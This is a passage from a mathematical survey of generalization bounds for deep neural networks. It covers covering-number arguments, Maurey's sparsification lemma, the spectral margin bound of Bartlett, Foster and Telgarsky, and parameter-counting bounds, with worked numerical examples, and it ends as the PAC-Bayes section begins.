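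The limit $s$ has to hold for both networks. Often one knows the norms of only one network and wants to know how far a perturbation can move its output. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, proved a version for this case, which they needed for a PAC-Bayes bound. Suppose each $W_j$ becomes $W_j+U_j$ with $\|U_j\|\le\|W_j\|/d$. Then the output moves by at most

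$$e\,B\left(\prod_{j=1}^d\|W_j\|\right)\sum_{j=1}^d\frac{\|U_j\|}{\|W_j\|}.$$

The proof follows the difference $\Delta_j$ between the original and perturbed signals after layer $j$, starting from $\Delta_0=0$. The next layer does two things to it. It stretches the existing difference by at most $\|W_{j+1}\|+\|U_{j+1}\|$, and it adds a new difference, because $U_{j+1}$ also acts on the original signal. Together,

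$$\Delta_{j+1}\le\Big(1+\frac1d\Big)\|W_{j+1}\|\,\Delta_j+\|U_{j+1}\|\,B\prod_{i\le j}\|W_i\|.$$

Working through all the layers gives the stated formula with $(1+1/d)^d$ in place of $e$. This factor is 2.59 for ten layers and approaches $e\approx2.72$ as the depth grows, without exceeding it. It accounts for the perturbed matrices, whose norms can be slightly larger than those of the original matrices used in the formula. The condition on $\|U_j\|$ has to tighten with depth to keep the factor bounded. If the norm of each of 100 layers could grow by 10%, the factor would be $1.1^{100}\approx13{,}800$.

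In the numerical example, changing every layer by 0.01 in spectral norm moves the output by at most $e\times0.1\approx0.27$. A margin is a difference between two scores, so it changes by at most $\sqrt2$ times as much, or about 0.38. A training example with margin 1 therefore keeps its predicted class.

### From weights to a cover

To build a cover, take one layer and choose as many $h\times h$ matrices of spectral norm at most $s$ as possible, with no two within distance $r$ of each other. Every other allowed matrix then lies within $r$ of a chosen one, since otherwise it could have been added. Long and Sedghi bound the number of chosen matrices by comparing volumes. Balls of radius $r/2$ around the chosen matrices do not overlap, and all fit inside one ball of radius $s+r/2$, which is at most $3s/2$ when $r\le s$. Volume in $h^2$ dimensions is proportional to the $h^2$-th power of the radius,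 so there are at most $(3s/r)^{h^2}$ chosen matrices.

Combining the choices for all $d$ layers gives at most $(3s/r)^P$ networks. By the first perturbation bound, every network in the class lies within $dBs^{d-1}r$ of one of them. Setting this distance equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $r$ gives

$$\ln\mathcal N_\infty(\varepsilon)\le P\,\ln\frac{3dBs^d}{\varepsilon},$$

where the distance between two networks is now their largest difference on any input of length at most $B$. A plain grid, which rounds each weight to a multiple of a small step, gives nearly the same result with an extra factor of about $h$ inside the logarithm. *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) has a bound of the same form for smooth activations, again with the depth as an exponent inside the logarithm.

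In the numerical example with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the logarithm is 5.7 and the whole expression is 570,000. The corresponding estimate for all 1-Lipschitz functions of 100 variables, $(L/\varepsilon)^n$, is $10^{100}$.

### An exponential inside a logarithm

The Lipschitz constant in the weights grows exponentially with depth, but only its logarithm enters the covering bound, and $\ln s^d=d\ln s$. To reach a generalization bound, recall that the ramp loss has slope $1/\gamma$, so it changes by at most $\sqrt2/\gamma$ times the change in the output. Inserting the cover into Dudley's integral gives

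$$\mathcal R(\mathcal F_\gamma)\le12\sqrt{\frac Pm\left(1+\ln\frac{3\sqrt2\,dBs^d}{\gamma}\right)}.$$

For fixed $s>1$ and a deep network, the right-hand side is of order $\sqrt{Pd\ln s/m}$. This is polynomial in the depth and width, even though the function can be exponentially sensitive to its weights.

In the numerical example, $\sqrt{P/m}=\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The table shows how much the logarithm adds when the spectral norms increase and everything else stays fixed, including $B=\gamma=1$. The rough sizes omit the constant 12.

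| Spectral norm of each layer | Product over ten layers | Factor from the logarithm | Rough size of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 10 | $10^{10}$ | 5.3 | 7.5 |

A ten-billion-fold increase in the product raises the bound by a factor of 2.4.

For a fully connected network, $Pd=d^2h^2$, which is the VC dimension up to a logarithm. If $s$ is a constant such as 2, the Lipschitz argument therefore gives about the same bound as the VC dimension. Its bound is better only when the spectral norms are so close to 1 that $d\ln s$ stays small, and then it is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. In the example, this reduces the bound from 4.5 to 1.41, ignoring the logarithm.

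### Shared weights and distance from initialization

Counting parameters helps more when a network reuses its weights. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of an image. The matrix for a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels on a $32\times32$ image has 4.3 billion entries. With $3\times3$ filters, each entry is either zero or a copy of one of 36,864 weights. Long and Sedghi cover the space of filters instead of the space of matrices, so each shared weight counts once and the number of pixels does not appear in their bound.

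They also measure how far training has moved the weights, rather than how large the weights are. Let $W_j^0$ be the initial matrix of layer $j$, with spectral norm 1, and let

$$\beta=\sum_{j=1}^d\|W_j-W_j^0\|.$$

The product of the final spectral norms is at most $\prod_j(1+\|W_j-W_j^0\|)$. For a given $\beta$ this is largest when every layer has moved equally far, which gives $(1+\beta/d)^d\le e^\beta$. Taking the logarithm turns $e^\beta$ into $\beta$. For inputs of length at most 1, margin $\gamma\le1$ and $\beta\ge5$, the average ramp loss on new data exceeds the average training loss by at most

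$$C\sqrt{\frac{P(\beta+\ln(1/\gamma))+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $C$ is an unspecified constant and $m$ has to be large enough. The depth enters through $P$ and $\beta$. If every layer moves by the same amount, both are proportional to $d$ and the bound grows linearly with depth.

For initial spectral norms up to $1+\nu$, a more general theorem adds $\nu d$ to $\beta$. With the standard initialization that Dirksen and colleagues studied, where square hidden matrices have norm about 2.8, this would add about 18 to $\beta$ for ten layers. Long and Sedghi also give a bound for small $\beta$, of order $(\beta/\gamma)\sqrt{P/m}$, which is zero if training leaves the weights unchanged. In the numerical example, even with $C=1$, this bound could fall below 1 only if $\beta$ were less than about 0.7, or 0.07 per layer.

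A third version adds a small multiple of the training loss and replaces the square root with a term of order $P(\beta+\ln(m/\gamma))/m$. It is tighter when the training loss is close to zero and examples outnumber weights. In the example, $P/m=2$, which is already larger than $\sqrt{P/m}$.

Long and Sedghi show the benefit of the logarithm with an example in which fully connected layers of width $h$ start as the identity. Training adds a matrix with entries $\pm1/\sqrt h$ and orthogonal rows to each layer, raising its spectral norm to 2. For ten layers of 128 units, 50,000 examples and margin 1, their formula gives about 5.7 without constants, which is still above 1. Their versions of the bounds by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and by Golowich and colleagues, which have products of norms outside the logarithm, give about 133,000 and $1.6\times10^{10}$. The example favors parameter counting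 because the added matrix acts with equal strength in every direction and the product of spectral norms is 1,024.

They also trained a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with varying numbers of channels. The measured gap increased with $P\beta$. When they made the network wider, the gap stayed almost flat. They suggest this is because wider networks move less from initialization. For the bound to stay flat too, $\beta$ would have to shrink in proportion to $1/P$.

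### Two ways of counting the same cover

Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks*, reach a similar bound without a grid. Suppose layer $j$ has $P_j$ weights and its (2,1) distance from initialization is at most $b_j$. They show that the layer's change since initialization is a weighted average of $2P_j$ fixed, simple maps. An unweighted average of $k$ of these maps, with repetition allowed, approximates this change with an error proportional to $b_j/\sqrt k$. All such averages together form the cover.

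There are at most $(2P_j)^k$ such averages, because each of the $k$ places has $2P_j$ options. There are also at most $(1+k)^{2P_j}$, because each map appears between 0 and $k$ times. With the first count, norms determine the size of the cover, as in the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky. The second leads to a parameter-counting bound. For a network without skip connections, and up to rounding, it is

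$$\mathcal R(\mathcal F_\gamma)\le12\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^d2P_j\big(\ln(1+d^2C_j^2)+2.7\big)},\qquad C_j=\frac{4B}\gamma\,\frac{b_j}{\|W_j\|}\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|.$$

The product of spectral norms is again inside the logarithm. The bound holds for every sample size, has explicit constants and places no limit on the initial norms. Graf and colleagues also extend it to residual networks, whose skip connections add a layer's input to a later output. In the numerical example, with distances measured from zero so that $b_j=20$, the bound is 96.

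In their measurements, the parameter-counting bound was far smaller than the norm-based one but responded much less to constraints on the norms. They trained a ResNet18-type network, without batch normalization, on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a harder task with 200 classes. The parameter-counting bound was about 880 on CIFAR-10 and 1,100 on Tiny ImageNet, while the norm-based bound was $10^{10}$ and $4.5\times10^{13}$. They then constrained the norms on CIFAR-10 as tightly as they could without increasing the test error. The measured generalization gap fell from 24 to 15 percentage points and the norm-based bound fell by a factor of about 56, while the parameter-counting bound fell by only 11%. Graf and colleagues conclude that the norm-based bound, though larger, is the better guide to how these networks behave.

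### How much a better cover could gain

The covers so far could be larger than necessary, since many settings of the weights give the same function. Reordering the units of a hidden layer changes nothing if their incoming and outgoing weights move with them. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) covers networks only up to such reorderings. In the numerical example, the nine hidden layers have $100!$ orderings each, so this would reduce the logarithm of the covering number, which is 570,000, by $9\ln(100!)\approx3{,}300$, or about 0.6%. The same paper uses the freedom to rescale ReLU units to set one incoming weight of each unit to its largest allowed size. Fixing one weight for each of the 900 hidden units leaves 99.1% of the weights free.

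Ou and Bölcskei's matching upper and lower bounds rule out a much larger gain for the class of all networks in which each weight is at most $b$ in size. The upper bound comes from a plain grid, and the lower bound from single-input networks whose graphs are zigzag lines. Such a network can place of order $h^2d$ equally spaced corners and choose each corner's height separately. Further layers amplify the heights exponentially, so the number of distinguishable heights per corner is exponential in the depth. The logarithm of this number is of order $d\ln(hb)+\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, as in the upper bound. The exponential sensitivity inside the logarithm therefore reflects functions that these networks can actually compute.

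The constants in the two bounds differ by a factor of almost three billion. Ou and Bölcskei chose the constants for a simple proof and note that improvements are possible. They also treat three variations:

- If at most $k$ weights are non-zero, $k$ replaces $h^2d$ in front of the logarithm whenever it is smaller.
- If each weight has a fixed number of bits, the logarithm of the covering number stops growing once $\varepsilon$ is small enough, at a value proportional to the total number of bits.
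- If the weights have no limit at all but the outputs are cut off at $\pm1$, the logarithm of the covering number is at most of order $h^2d^2\ln(hd)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ in mean-square distance. This is the VC dimension again.

Restricting the class can still make its cover much smaller. If each weight is limited only to magnitude 1, a $100\times100$ matrix can have spectral norm 100. For a network of the example's size and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the logarithm in Ou and Bölcskei's formula is about 48 under this limit. Limiting the spectral norms to 1 reduces the logarithm to 5.7, but the factor $P$ in front of it is the same under both constraints.

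### When weights outnumber examples

That factor is harmless if one can choose the network's size to suit the data. Statisticians do this when they use networks to estimate an unknown smooth function from noisy values. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks*, let the number of non-zero weights grow more slowly than the number of examples. For a function with smoothness 2 on a 16-dimensional surface, the number of weights grows like $m^{0.8}$ up to logarithmic factors, and $m^{0.8}$ is about 5,700 for 50,000 examples. Ou and Bölcskei use their covering bound to show that networks with fixed width, and depth of order $m^{1/6}$, estimate 1-Lipschitz functions on $[0,1]$ with a mean squared error of order $m^{-2/3}$. No method can achieve a better rate, and the best earlier result for such networks had an extra factor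 of $(\ln m)^6$.

Image classifiers usually have far more weights than examples. For the Inception network of Zhang and colleagues, $\sqrt{P/m}$ alone is 5.7, and constants make the bound even larger. In the numerical example with spectral norms of 1, even the simpler bound from a single cover falls below 1 only with about 66 examples per weight, or 6.6 million in total.

Because of the logarithm, the bound also differs little between true and random labels. If the product of spectral norms were a thousand times larger for a network trained on random labels than for one trained on true labels, the bound in the example would rise only from 3.1 to 4.8. Zhang and colleagues measured generalization gaps of 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random labels.

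A bound can improve on this only by replacing $P$ with something smaller. Li, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *On Tighter Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, use the rank $r$ of the weight matrices, since an $h\times h$ matrix of rank $r$ has about $2hr$ free parameters. Up to logarithmic factors, their bound is $\sqrt{dhr/m}$ times a limit on the norm of the network's Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs), divided by the margin. If every matrix in the example had four singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, its Frobenius norm would be 2, as required, and the bound would be roughly 0.28.

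However, matrices with similar norms can have very different ranks. A matrix with one singular value of 1 and ninety-nine of 0.17 has the same spectral norm as the previous matrix and almost the same Frobenius norm. Its rank is 100, and the bound returns to roughly 1.41. Norm-based bounds depend on how large the singular values are, so they can assign similar capacities to both matrices.

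## The spectral margin bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky

Removing the number of weights from a bound requires a cover whose size depends on the norms of the weight matrices and hardly at all on how many entries they have. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky built such a cover in 2017 by approximating the outputs that the weights produce on the training inputs, one layer at a time, rather than the weights themselves.

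### The theorem

Let the activation function after layer $j$ have Lipschitz constant $\rho_j$ and map zero to zero. For each layer, choose a reference matrix $M_j$ of the same shape as $W_j$ before seeing the data. The spectral complexity of the network is

$$R_W=\left(\prod_{j=1}^d\rho_j\|W_j\|\right)\left(\sum_{j=1}^d\left(\frac{\|W_j^\top-M_j^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|W_j\|}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

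Bartlett and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every network $f$ of this form and every margin threshold $\gamma>0$ satisfy

$$L(f)\le\hat L_\gamma(f)+\tilde O\left(\frac{B\,R_W}{\gamma\sqrt m}\,\ln h+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}\right).$$

$\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors, including a factor of $\ln m$. $B$ can be the root-mean-square Euclidean norm of the training inputs, which is at most the largest norm among them.

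The first bracket in $R_W$ is the familiar upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant with respect to its input. For the ReLU, $\rho_j=1$, but $\rho_j$ can be larger for operations such as max-pooling, which replaces each group of units with its largest value. Max-pooling has Lipschitz constant 1 if the groups do not overlap, but the constant can be as large as 3 if each unit belongs to nine groups.

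The second bracket, the layer factor, measures how far each matrix is from its reference matrix $M_j$, relative to its spectral norm. Bartlett and colleagues suggest $M_j=0$ for plain networks such as AlexNet. For residual networks they suggest the identity, since a layer that passes its input on unchanged should not count as complex. In a network of ten $100\times100$ identity matrices, for example, each matrix has a (2,1) norm of 100 and a spectral norm of 1, so the layer factor is about 3,160 with $M_j=0$ and zero with $M_j$ equal to the identity. The reference matrices do not affect the first bracket, which always contains the full spectral norms.

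Doubling one layer's weight matrix and halving the next layer's does not change the spectral complexity when $M_j=0$. It can change when the reference matrices are non-zero, because the rescaled weight matrices may lie farther from them.

Dividing by $\gamma$ cancels the overall scale of the scores when $M_j=0$. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that the norms are as necessary as the margin. A formula with $\gamma$ in the denominator and no norms in the numerator could not be a valid bound, because scaling up the weights would make it arbitrarily small without changing the test error.

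The theorem does not explain why training should find weights with large margins relative to their norms. Bartlett and colleagues identify this explanation as what is missing from their analysis.

### Covering the outputs of one layer

For a single layer with weight matrix $W$, let $Z$ be the matrix whose columns are the $m$ vectors that enter the layer. The columns of $WZ$ are the layer's outputs on the training set before the activation. The first step of the proof is to find a finite list of matrices such that every $WZ$ with $\|W^\top\|_{2,1}\le b$ lies within Frobenius distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them.

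Row $l$ of $Z$, written $z_l$, holds the signal of unit $l$ on all $m$ examples. Row $k$ of $WZ$ is the combination $\sum_lW_{kl}z_l$. So $WZ$ is a weighted sum of very simple matrices. Each of them has one non-zero row, which is a copy of some $z_l$ rescaled to length 1, with a plus or minus sign. With at most $h$ signals to copy, $h$ rows to put them in and two signs, there are at most $2h^2$ simple matrices. The weight on the one that copies $z_l$ into row $k$ is $|W_{kl}|\,\|z_l\|$, and the total weight is

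$$\sum_k\sum_l|W_{kl}|\,\|z_l\|\;\le\;\sum_k\|w_k\|\,\|Z\|_F\;=\;\|W^\top\|_{2,1}\|Z\|_F\;\le\;b\,\|Z\|_F,$$

where $w_k$ is row $k$ of $W$. The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to each row separately. This is where the (2,1) norm comes from.

The next step uses Maurey's sparsification lemma, a sampling argument that Gilles Pisier published in 1980. Let $A=b\|Z\|_F$ and suppose for simplicity that the weights add up to exactly $A$. (If they add up to less, we can make up the difference by adding a simple matrix and its negative in equal amounts.) Draw a simple matrix at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and multiply it by $A$. The expected result is exactly $WZ$. A single draw is a poor approximation because it has only one non-zero row, but the average of $k$ independent draws has expected squared distance at most $A^2/k$ from $WZ$, because the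 errors of independent draws are uncorrelated and each draw has length $A$.

At least one possible outcome must be as good as the expectation. So for every permitted $W$, some average of $k$ scaled simple matrices lies within $A/\sqrt k$ of $WZ$. The randomness has now done its job and disappears from the proof. The cover is the list of all such averages, and it has at most $(2h^2)^k$ members, since each of the $k$ draws has at most $2h^2$ possible results. Choosing $k$ so that $A/\sqrt k=\varepsilon$ gives, up to rounding,

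$$\ln\mathcal N(\varepsilon)\le\frac{b^2\,\|Z\|_F^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln(2h^2).$$

The number of draws depends only on the norms and the desired accuracy, much as the sample size of an opinion poll barely depends on the size of the country. The dimension affects only the number of options per draw, which appears inside the logarithm.

The volume argument of Long and Sedghi gives $h^2\ln(3s/r)$ for the logarithm of a single layer's covering number. With $b=20$, $s=1$, inputs to the layer of length at most 1 and a root-mean-square error of 0.5 per example, Maurey's lemma needs 1,600 draws. At width 100, it gives a logarithm of about 15,800, compared with 17,900 from the volume argument. At width 1,000 with the same norms, the values are 23,200 and 1.8 million. The volume argument gives the smaller value when the allowed error is small enough, because halving the error multiplies the value from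 Maurey's lemma by four but adds only $0.69h^2$ to the value from the volume argument.

### The choice of norm

Maurey's lemma was already a standard tool for linear predictors. *Covering Number Bounds of Certain Regularized Linear Function Classes* (Zhang, 2002) compared covering bounds from the lemma with bounds from online learning. Bartlett and colleagues extended the technique from weight vectors to weight matrices, which gives more freedom in choosing the norm.

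Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky used the entrywise $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values of all entries, in their preprint before moving to the (2,1) norm. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) contains a short proof for the $\ell_1$ norm that does not rescale each $z_l$ to length 1. The total weight is then the sum of the $|W_{kl}|$, and each simple matrix has length at most $\|Z\|_F$. This length bound is loose because it allows each unit's signal to be as long as all the signals together. The Cauchy–Schwarz step uses the actual lengths instead.

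The improvement is largest when the entries within each row are equal in size. A row of Euclidean length 0.2 with 100 equal entries has an $\ell_1$ norm of 2, so a matrix with 100 such rows has an $\ell_1$ norm of 200 and a (2,1) norm of 20. The improvement is at most a factor of the square root of the number of columns. If each row has only one non-zero entry, the two norms are equal.

The Frobenius norm is smaller still, but using it in the covering lemma introduces an extra factor of $\sqrt h$ in the final bound, and $\sqrt h\,\|W\|_F$ is never smaller than $\|W^\top\|_{2,1}$. For this reason, *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the (2,1) version as tighter than the corresponding Frobenius version, which is the form of the PAC-Bayes bound.

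### Passing the cover through the network

A cover for one layer takes the layer's input as given, but in a deep network that input depends on all the earlier weights. The proof therefore builds the cover layer by layer. Let $X_0$ be the matrix of training inputs and $X_j$ the true signals after layer $j$. Suppose $\hat X_{j-1}$ is an approximation to $X_{j-1}$ from the part of the cover that already exists. Now cover all the matrices $W_j\hat X_{j-1}$, pick a member within $\varepsilon_j$ of the right one and apply the activation to get $\hat X_j$. By the triangle inequality,

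$$\|X_j-\hat X_j\|_F\le\rho_j\|W_j\|\,\|X_{j-1}-\hat X_{j-1}\|_F+\rho_j\varepsilon_j.$$

The layer stretches the old error by at most $\rho_j\|W_j\|$ and adds a new one. Following all the errors to the output gives a total of at most

$$\sum_{j=1}^d\varepsilon_j\,\rho_j\prod_{l>j}\rho_l\|W_l\|.$$

If every weight matrix in a ten-layer ReLU network has spectral norm 2, an error of 0.001 in the first layer's output can grow to 0.51 at the network's output, while the same error in the last layer's output does not grow. The early layers of such a network therefore need much finer covers than the later ones.

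Each approximation to layer $j-1$ needs its own cover for layer $j$, so the cover sizes multiply and their logarithms add. By Maurey's lemma, layer $j$ contributes at most $b_j^2\|\hat X_{j-1}\|_F^2\ln(2h^2)/\varepsilon_j^2$ to this sum, where $b_j$ is the upper bound on $\|W_j^\top-M_j^\top\|_{2,1}$. The reference matrix $M_j$ does not increase the cover size, because one can cover the matrices $(W_j-M_j)\hat X_{j-1}$ and then add the fixed matrix $M_j\hat X_{j-1}$ to every member of the cover.

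This count requires a limit on the length of $\hat X_{j-1}$. If $\|W_i\|\le s_i$ for each $i$, the true signals satisfy $\|X_{j-1}\|_F\le\|X_0\|_F\prod_{i<j}\rho_is_i$. In *ECE543 Project Paper*, a student's detailed account of the proof, Yang (2019) stresses that the approximations must themselves be outputs of permitted networks, so that the same limit applies to them. The averages from Maurey's lemma need not be such outputs, but one can replace each average with the nearest matrix that permitted weights can produce. These matrices form a convex set, so the replacement never moves the average farther from any of them.

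This proof builds on older covering proofs for neural networks, which worked unit by unit and covered the weights themselves, and whose results included the number of weights as a factor. This proof instead carries forward from each layer only a list of possible signals on the $m$ training inputs.

Wei and Ma (2020), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, showed that the argument works for any layers that each have a small cover, provided that the signals entering each layer have limited length and the rest of the network after it is Lipschitz. Bartlett and colleagues use products of spectral norms to meet both of these conditions. The product over the earlier layers limits the length of the signal, and the product over the later layers limits the growth of the error.

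### Dividing the error budget

It remains to choose the $\varepsilon_j$. Let $a_j=\varepsilon_j\rho_j\prod_{l>j}\rho_ls_l$ be the error that layer $j$ contributes at the output, so that the $a_j$ must add up to the total permitted error $\varepsilon$. Write $c_j=b_j/s_j$. In the expression for the size of layer $j$'s cover, the norms of the earlier layers come from the length of the signal and those of the later layers come from $\varepsilon_j$. Together they give the full product with only $s_j$ missing, and the logarithm of the covering number is at most

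$$\|X_0\|_F^2\,\ln(2h^2)\left(\prod_{i=1}^d\rho_i^2s_i^2\right)\sum_{j=1}^d\frac{c_j^2}{a_j^2}.$$

So the task is to minimize $\sum_jc_j^2/a_j^2$ while keeping $\sum_ja_j=\varepsilon$. At the minimum, moving a little error from one layer to another must not help, so the derivative $-2c_j^2/a_j^3$ has to be the same for every layer. This makes $a_j$ proportional to $c_j^{2/3}$:

$$a_j=\varepsilon\,\frac{c_j^{2/3}}{\sum_ic_i^{2/3}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\sum_j\frac{c_j^2}{a_j^2}=\frac1{\varepsilon^2}\left(\sum_jc_j^{2/3}\right)^3.$$

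The exponent 2/3 comes from this division of the error. The exponent 3/2 appears when Dudley's integral takes the square root of the cube.

With two layers and $c_1=1$, $c_2=8$, the best division gives the second layer four fifths of the allowed error, and the sum is $125/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $260/\varepsilon^2$ for an equal division. When all $d$ layers have the same ratio $c$, an equal division is best and the sum is $c^2d^3/\varepsilon^2$. One factor of $d$ comes from adding up $d$ covers. The other two arise because each layer may cause only $1/d$ of the total error, and a cover that is $d$ times as accurate needs $d^2$ times as many draws.

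### From the cover to the test error

The cover so far is for the network's scores, but the bound needs one for the ramp loss. Changing the scores changes the margin by at most twice the largest change in any single score, so the ramp loss changes by at most $2/\gamma$ times that largest change. This holds for any number of classes, which is why that number does not appear explicitly in the theorem. According to Bartlett and colleagues, earlier work mostly analysed each class's score separately, which introduced a factor of the square root of the number of classes.

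The logarithm of the covering number for the ramp losses therefore has the form $C^2/\varepsilon^2$, with

$$C=\frac{2\|X_0\|_F}\gamma\sqrt{\ln(2h^2)}\left(\prod_{j=1}^d\rho_js_j\right)\left(\sum_{j=1}^d\left(\frac{b_j}{s_j}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

This is exactly the case for which Dudley's integral gives a complexity of order $C\ln m/m$. With $\|X_0\|_F\le B\sqrt m$ and the constants that Yang obtains, every network within the chosen limits satisfies

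$$L(f)\le\hat L_\gamma(f)+\frac8m+\frac{48B\ln m\sqrt{\ln(2h^2)}}{\gamma\sqrt m}\left(\prod_{j=1}^d\rho_js_j\right)\left(\sum_{j=1}^d\left(\frac{b_j}{s_j}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

This inequality holds only for limits $s_j$, $b_j$ and a threshold $\gamma$ chosen before training. The last step extends it to all weights and thresholds with the usual union bound over levels. Bartlett and colleagues let each norm limit run through the multiples of $1/d$ and $\gamma$ change by factors of two. Level $k$ of each norm limit gets a share $1/(k(k+1))$ of the failure probability, and these shares add up to 1.

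The levels are spaced $1/d$ apart to limit the effect of rounding up. Rounding a spectral norm of 1 up to the next level gives at most $1+1/d$, and over all the layers this multiplies the product by less than $e$. If the levels were powers of two, rounding up could almost double every spectral norm and multiply the bound by nearly $2^d$.

The union bound also replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with a sum that has two logarithms for each layer. In the numerical example, this raises the last term from about 0.02 to 0.13, which is small compared with the main term but would be noticeable in a bound that was otherwise close to the true error. Yang also found a small gap in this step for thresholds $\gamma$ larger than $m/2$, and closed it by allowing all powers of two, including negative powers.

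### The numerical example

In the example, every spectral norm is 1 and every (2,1) norm is 20. With $M_j=0$, the layer factor is $(10\times20^{2/3})^{3/2}=10^{3/2}\times20\approx632$, and the rough size of the bound is

$$\frac{10^{3/2}\times20}{\sqrt{50{,}000}}\approx2.8.$$

This rough size is smaller than the 4.5 from the VC dimension, but larger than the 1.41 from counting parameters without the logarithm. It omits constants and logarithms that together contribute a factor of about 1,600, so the inequality above gives about 4,600. Reducing even the rough size to 1 would take 400,000 examples, or four per weight.

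The result depends heavily on how the weights are spread over the rows. In the table, $d=10$, $h=100$, $B=\gamma=1$ and all spectral norms are 1.

| Every weight matrix has | Frobenius norm | (2,1) norm | Rough size of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One non-zero row, of length 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Four orthogonal rows of length 1, the rest zero | 2 | 4 | 0.57 |
| 100 rows of length 0.2 (the example) | 2 | 20 | 2.8 |
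| 100 orthogonal rows of length 1 | 10 | 100 | 14 |

The second and third rows of the table have the same spectral and Frobenius norms, but their bounds differ by a factor of five. In the last row, the matrices are orthogonal, and the bound is three times as large as the VC-dimension bound. For an $h\times h$ matrix, $\|W^\top\|_{2,1}/\|W\|$ ranges from 1 to $h$. Near the upper end, the bound is of order $d^{3/2}h/\sqrt m$, which is $d$ times as large as $\sqrt{P/m}$. Replacing the number of weights with norms therefore helps only if most singular values of each matrix are small compared with the largest, or if the layers stay close to their reference matrices.

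Unlike the rank-based bound of Li and colleagues, this bound depends only weakly on small singular values. If its rows have equal Euclidean norms, the full-rank matrix with one singular value of 1 and ninety-nine of 0.17 has a (2,1) norm of 19.7, and the bound is still about 2.8.

The bound also still depends on the width. If the matrices grew to $1{,}000\times1{,}000$ while their Frobenius norms stayed at 2 and the rows within each matrix still had equal norms, the (2,1) norm would rise to 63 and the bound to 8.9. The parameter-counting bound would grow faster, from 1.41 to 14.

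### What remains of the depth

Bartlett and colleagues describe their bound as free of explicit dependence on the number of layers, apart from logarithms and the ranges of the sums and products. Those ranges matter. Golowich and colleagues observed that when $M_j=0$, every ratio in the layer factor is at least 1, because no matrix has a (2,1) norm below its spectral norm. The layer factor is then at least $d^{3/2}$, and the bound is never smaller than about

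$$\frac B\gamma\left(\prod_{j=1}^d\|W_j\|\right)\sqrt{\frac{d^3}m}.$$

Even if the product of spectral norms is 1 and $B=\gamma$, the bound becomes vacuous once the depth $d$ is of order $m^{1/3}$, which is about 37 layers for 50,000 examples. With a ratio of 20 in each layer, as in the example, the bound becomes vacuous at only five layers.

Yang disputed this, on the grounds that one can move the product inside the sum,

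$$\left(\sum_{j=1}^d\left(\|W_j^\top\|_{2,1}\prod_{i\ne j}\|W_i\|\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2},$$

so that no factor of $d^{3/2}$ is visible. But each of the $d$ terms is still at least the full product of spectral norms to the power 2/3, so the sum has the same minimum. Reference matrices are a better way out. The ratio can fall below 1 when a layer is close to a non-zero $M_j$, and the minimum no longer applies. For the layer factor to stay constant as the network deepens, though, each layer's (2,1) distance from its reference would have to shrink like $d^{-3/2}$, relative to its spectral norm.

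For some networks the factor $d^{3/2}$ comes from the proof and not from the functions. If every weight matrix after the first is a single number, a ReLU network of any depth computes either zero or the ReLU of a linear predictor. Its complexity is of order $MB/\sqrt m$, where $M$ is the product of the layers' norms, which does not grow with depth for fixed $M$. The factor still appears in the bound because the covering argument allows each layer only $1/d$ of the total error and sums over $d$ covers.

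The product of the spectral norms is a larger problem. Doubling every entry of every matrix in the example, with the same margin, would raise the product to 1,024 and the rough size of the bound from 2.8 to about 2,900. A bound based on counting parameters gives 4.8 for the same spectral norms.

Products of spectral norms are still much easier to control than products of Frobenius norms, which other norm-based bounds use. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) considers matrices of rank $r$ whose non-zero singular values all equal 1. For a network with $d$ such layers, a bound with a product of Frobenius norms requires on the order of $r^d$ examples, while the product of spectral norms is 1, and one can keep it at 1 during training. With $r=4$ and 20 layers, $r^d$ is about $10^{12}$. The spectral bound would need roughly 3.2 million examples if each layer's (2,1) norm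 were 20.

When the spectral norms are unconstrained, the gap between the worst case and real data can be large. Wei and Ma note that the worst-case Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs can be exponentially larger than the typical value on training or test examples. The matrices in the example show how this can happen, since each has a spectral norm of 1 but shrinks a vector in a random direction to about a fifth of its length. Some of this looseness is unavoidable for a bound that uses only norms, because Bartlett and colleagues proved a lower bound that contains the product of spectral norms. Their lower bound does not contain the layer factor $d^{3/2}$, so it does not rule out a better proof that removes this factor.

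## The PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro

In July 2017, a month after the first version of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's paper, Neyshabur and colleagues published a bound with the same product of spectral norms and a much shorter proof. Instead of using covers, the proof adds random noise to the trained weights and bounds how much noise can be added before the predictions change significantly. If the weights tolerate a lot of noise, a short, rough description of them is enough to reproduce the predictions, and a network with such a description is unlikely to overfit much.

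### The PAC-Bayes inequality

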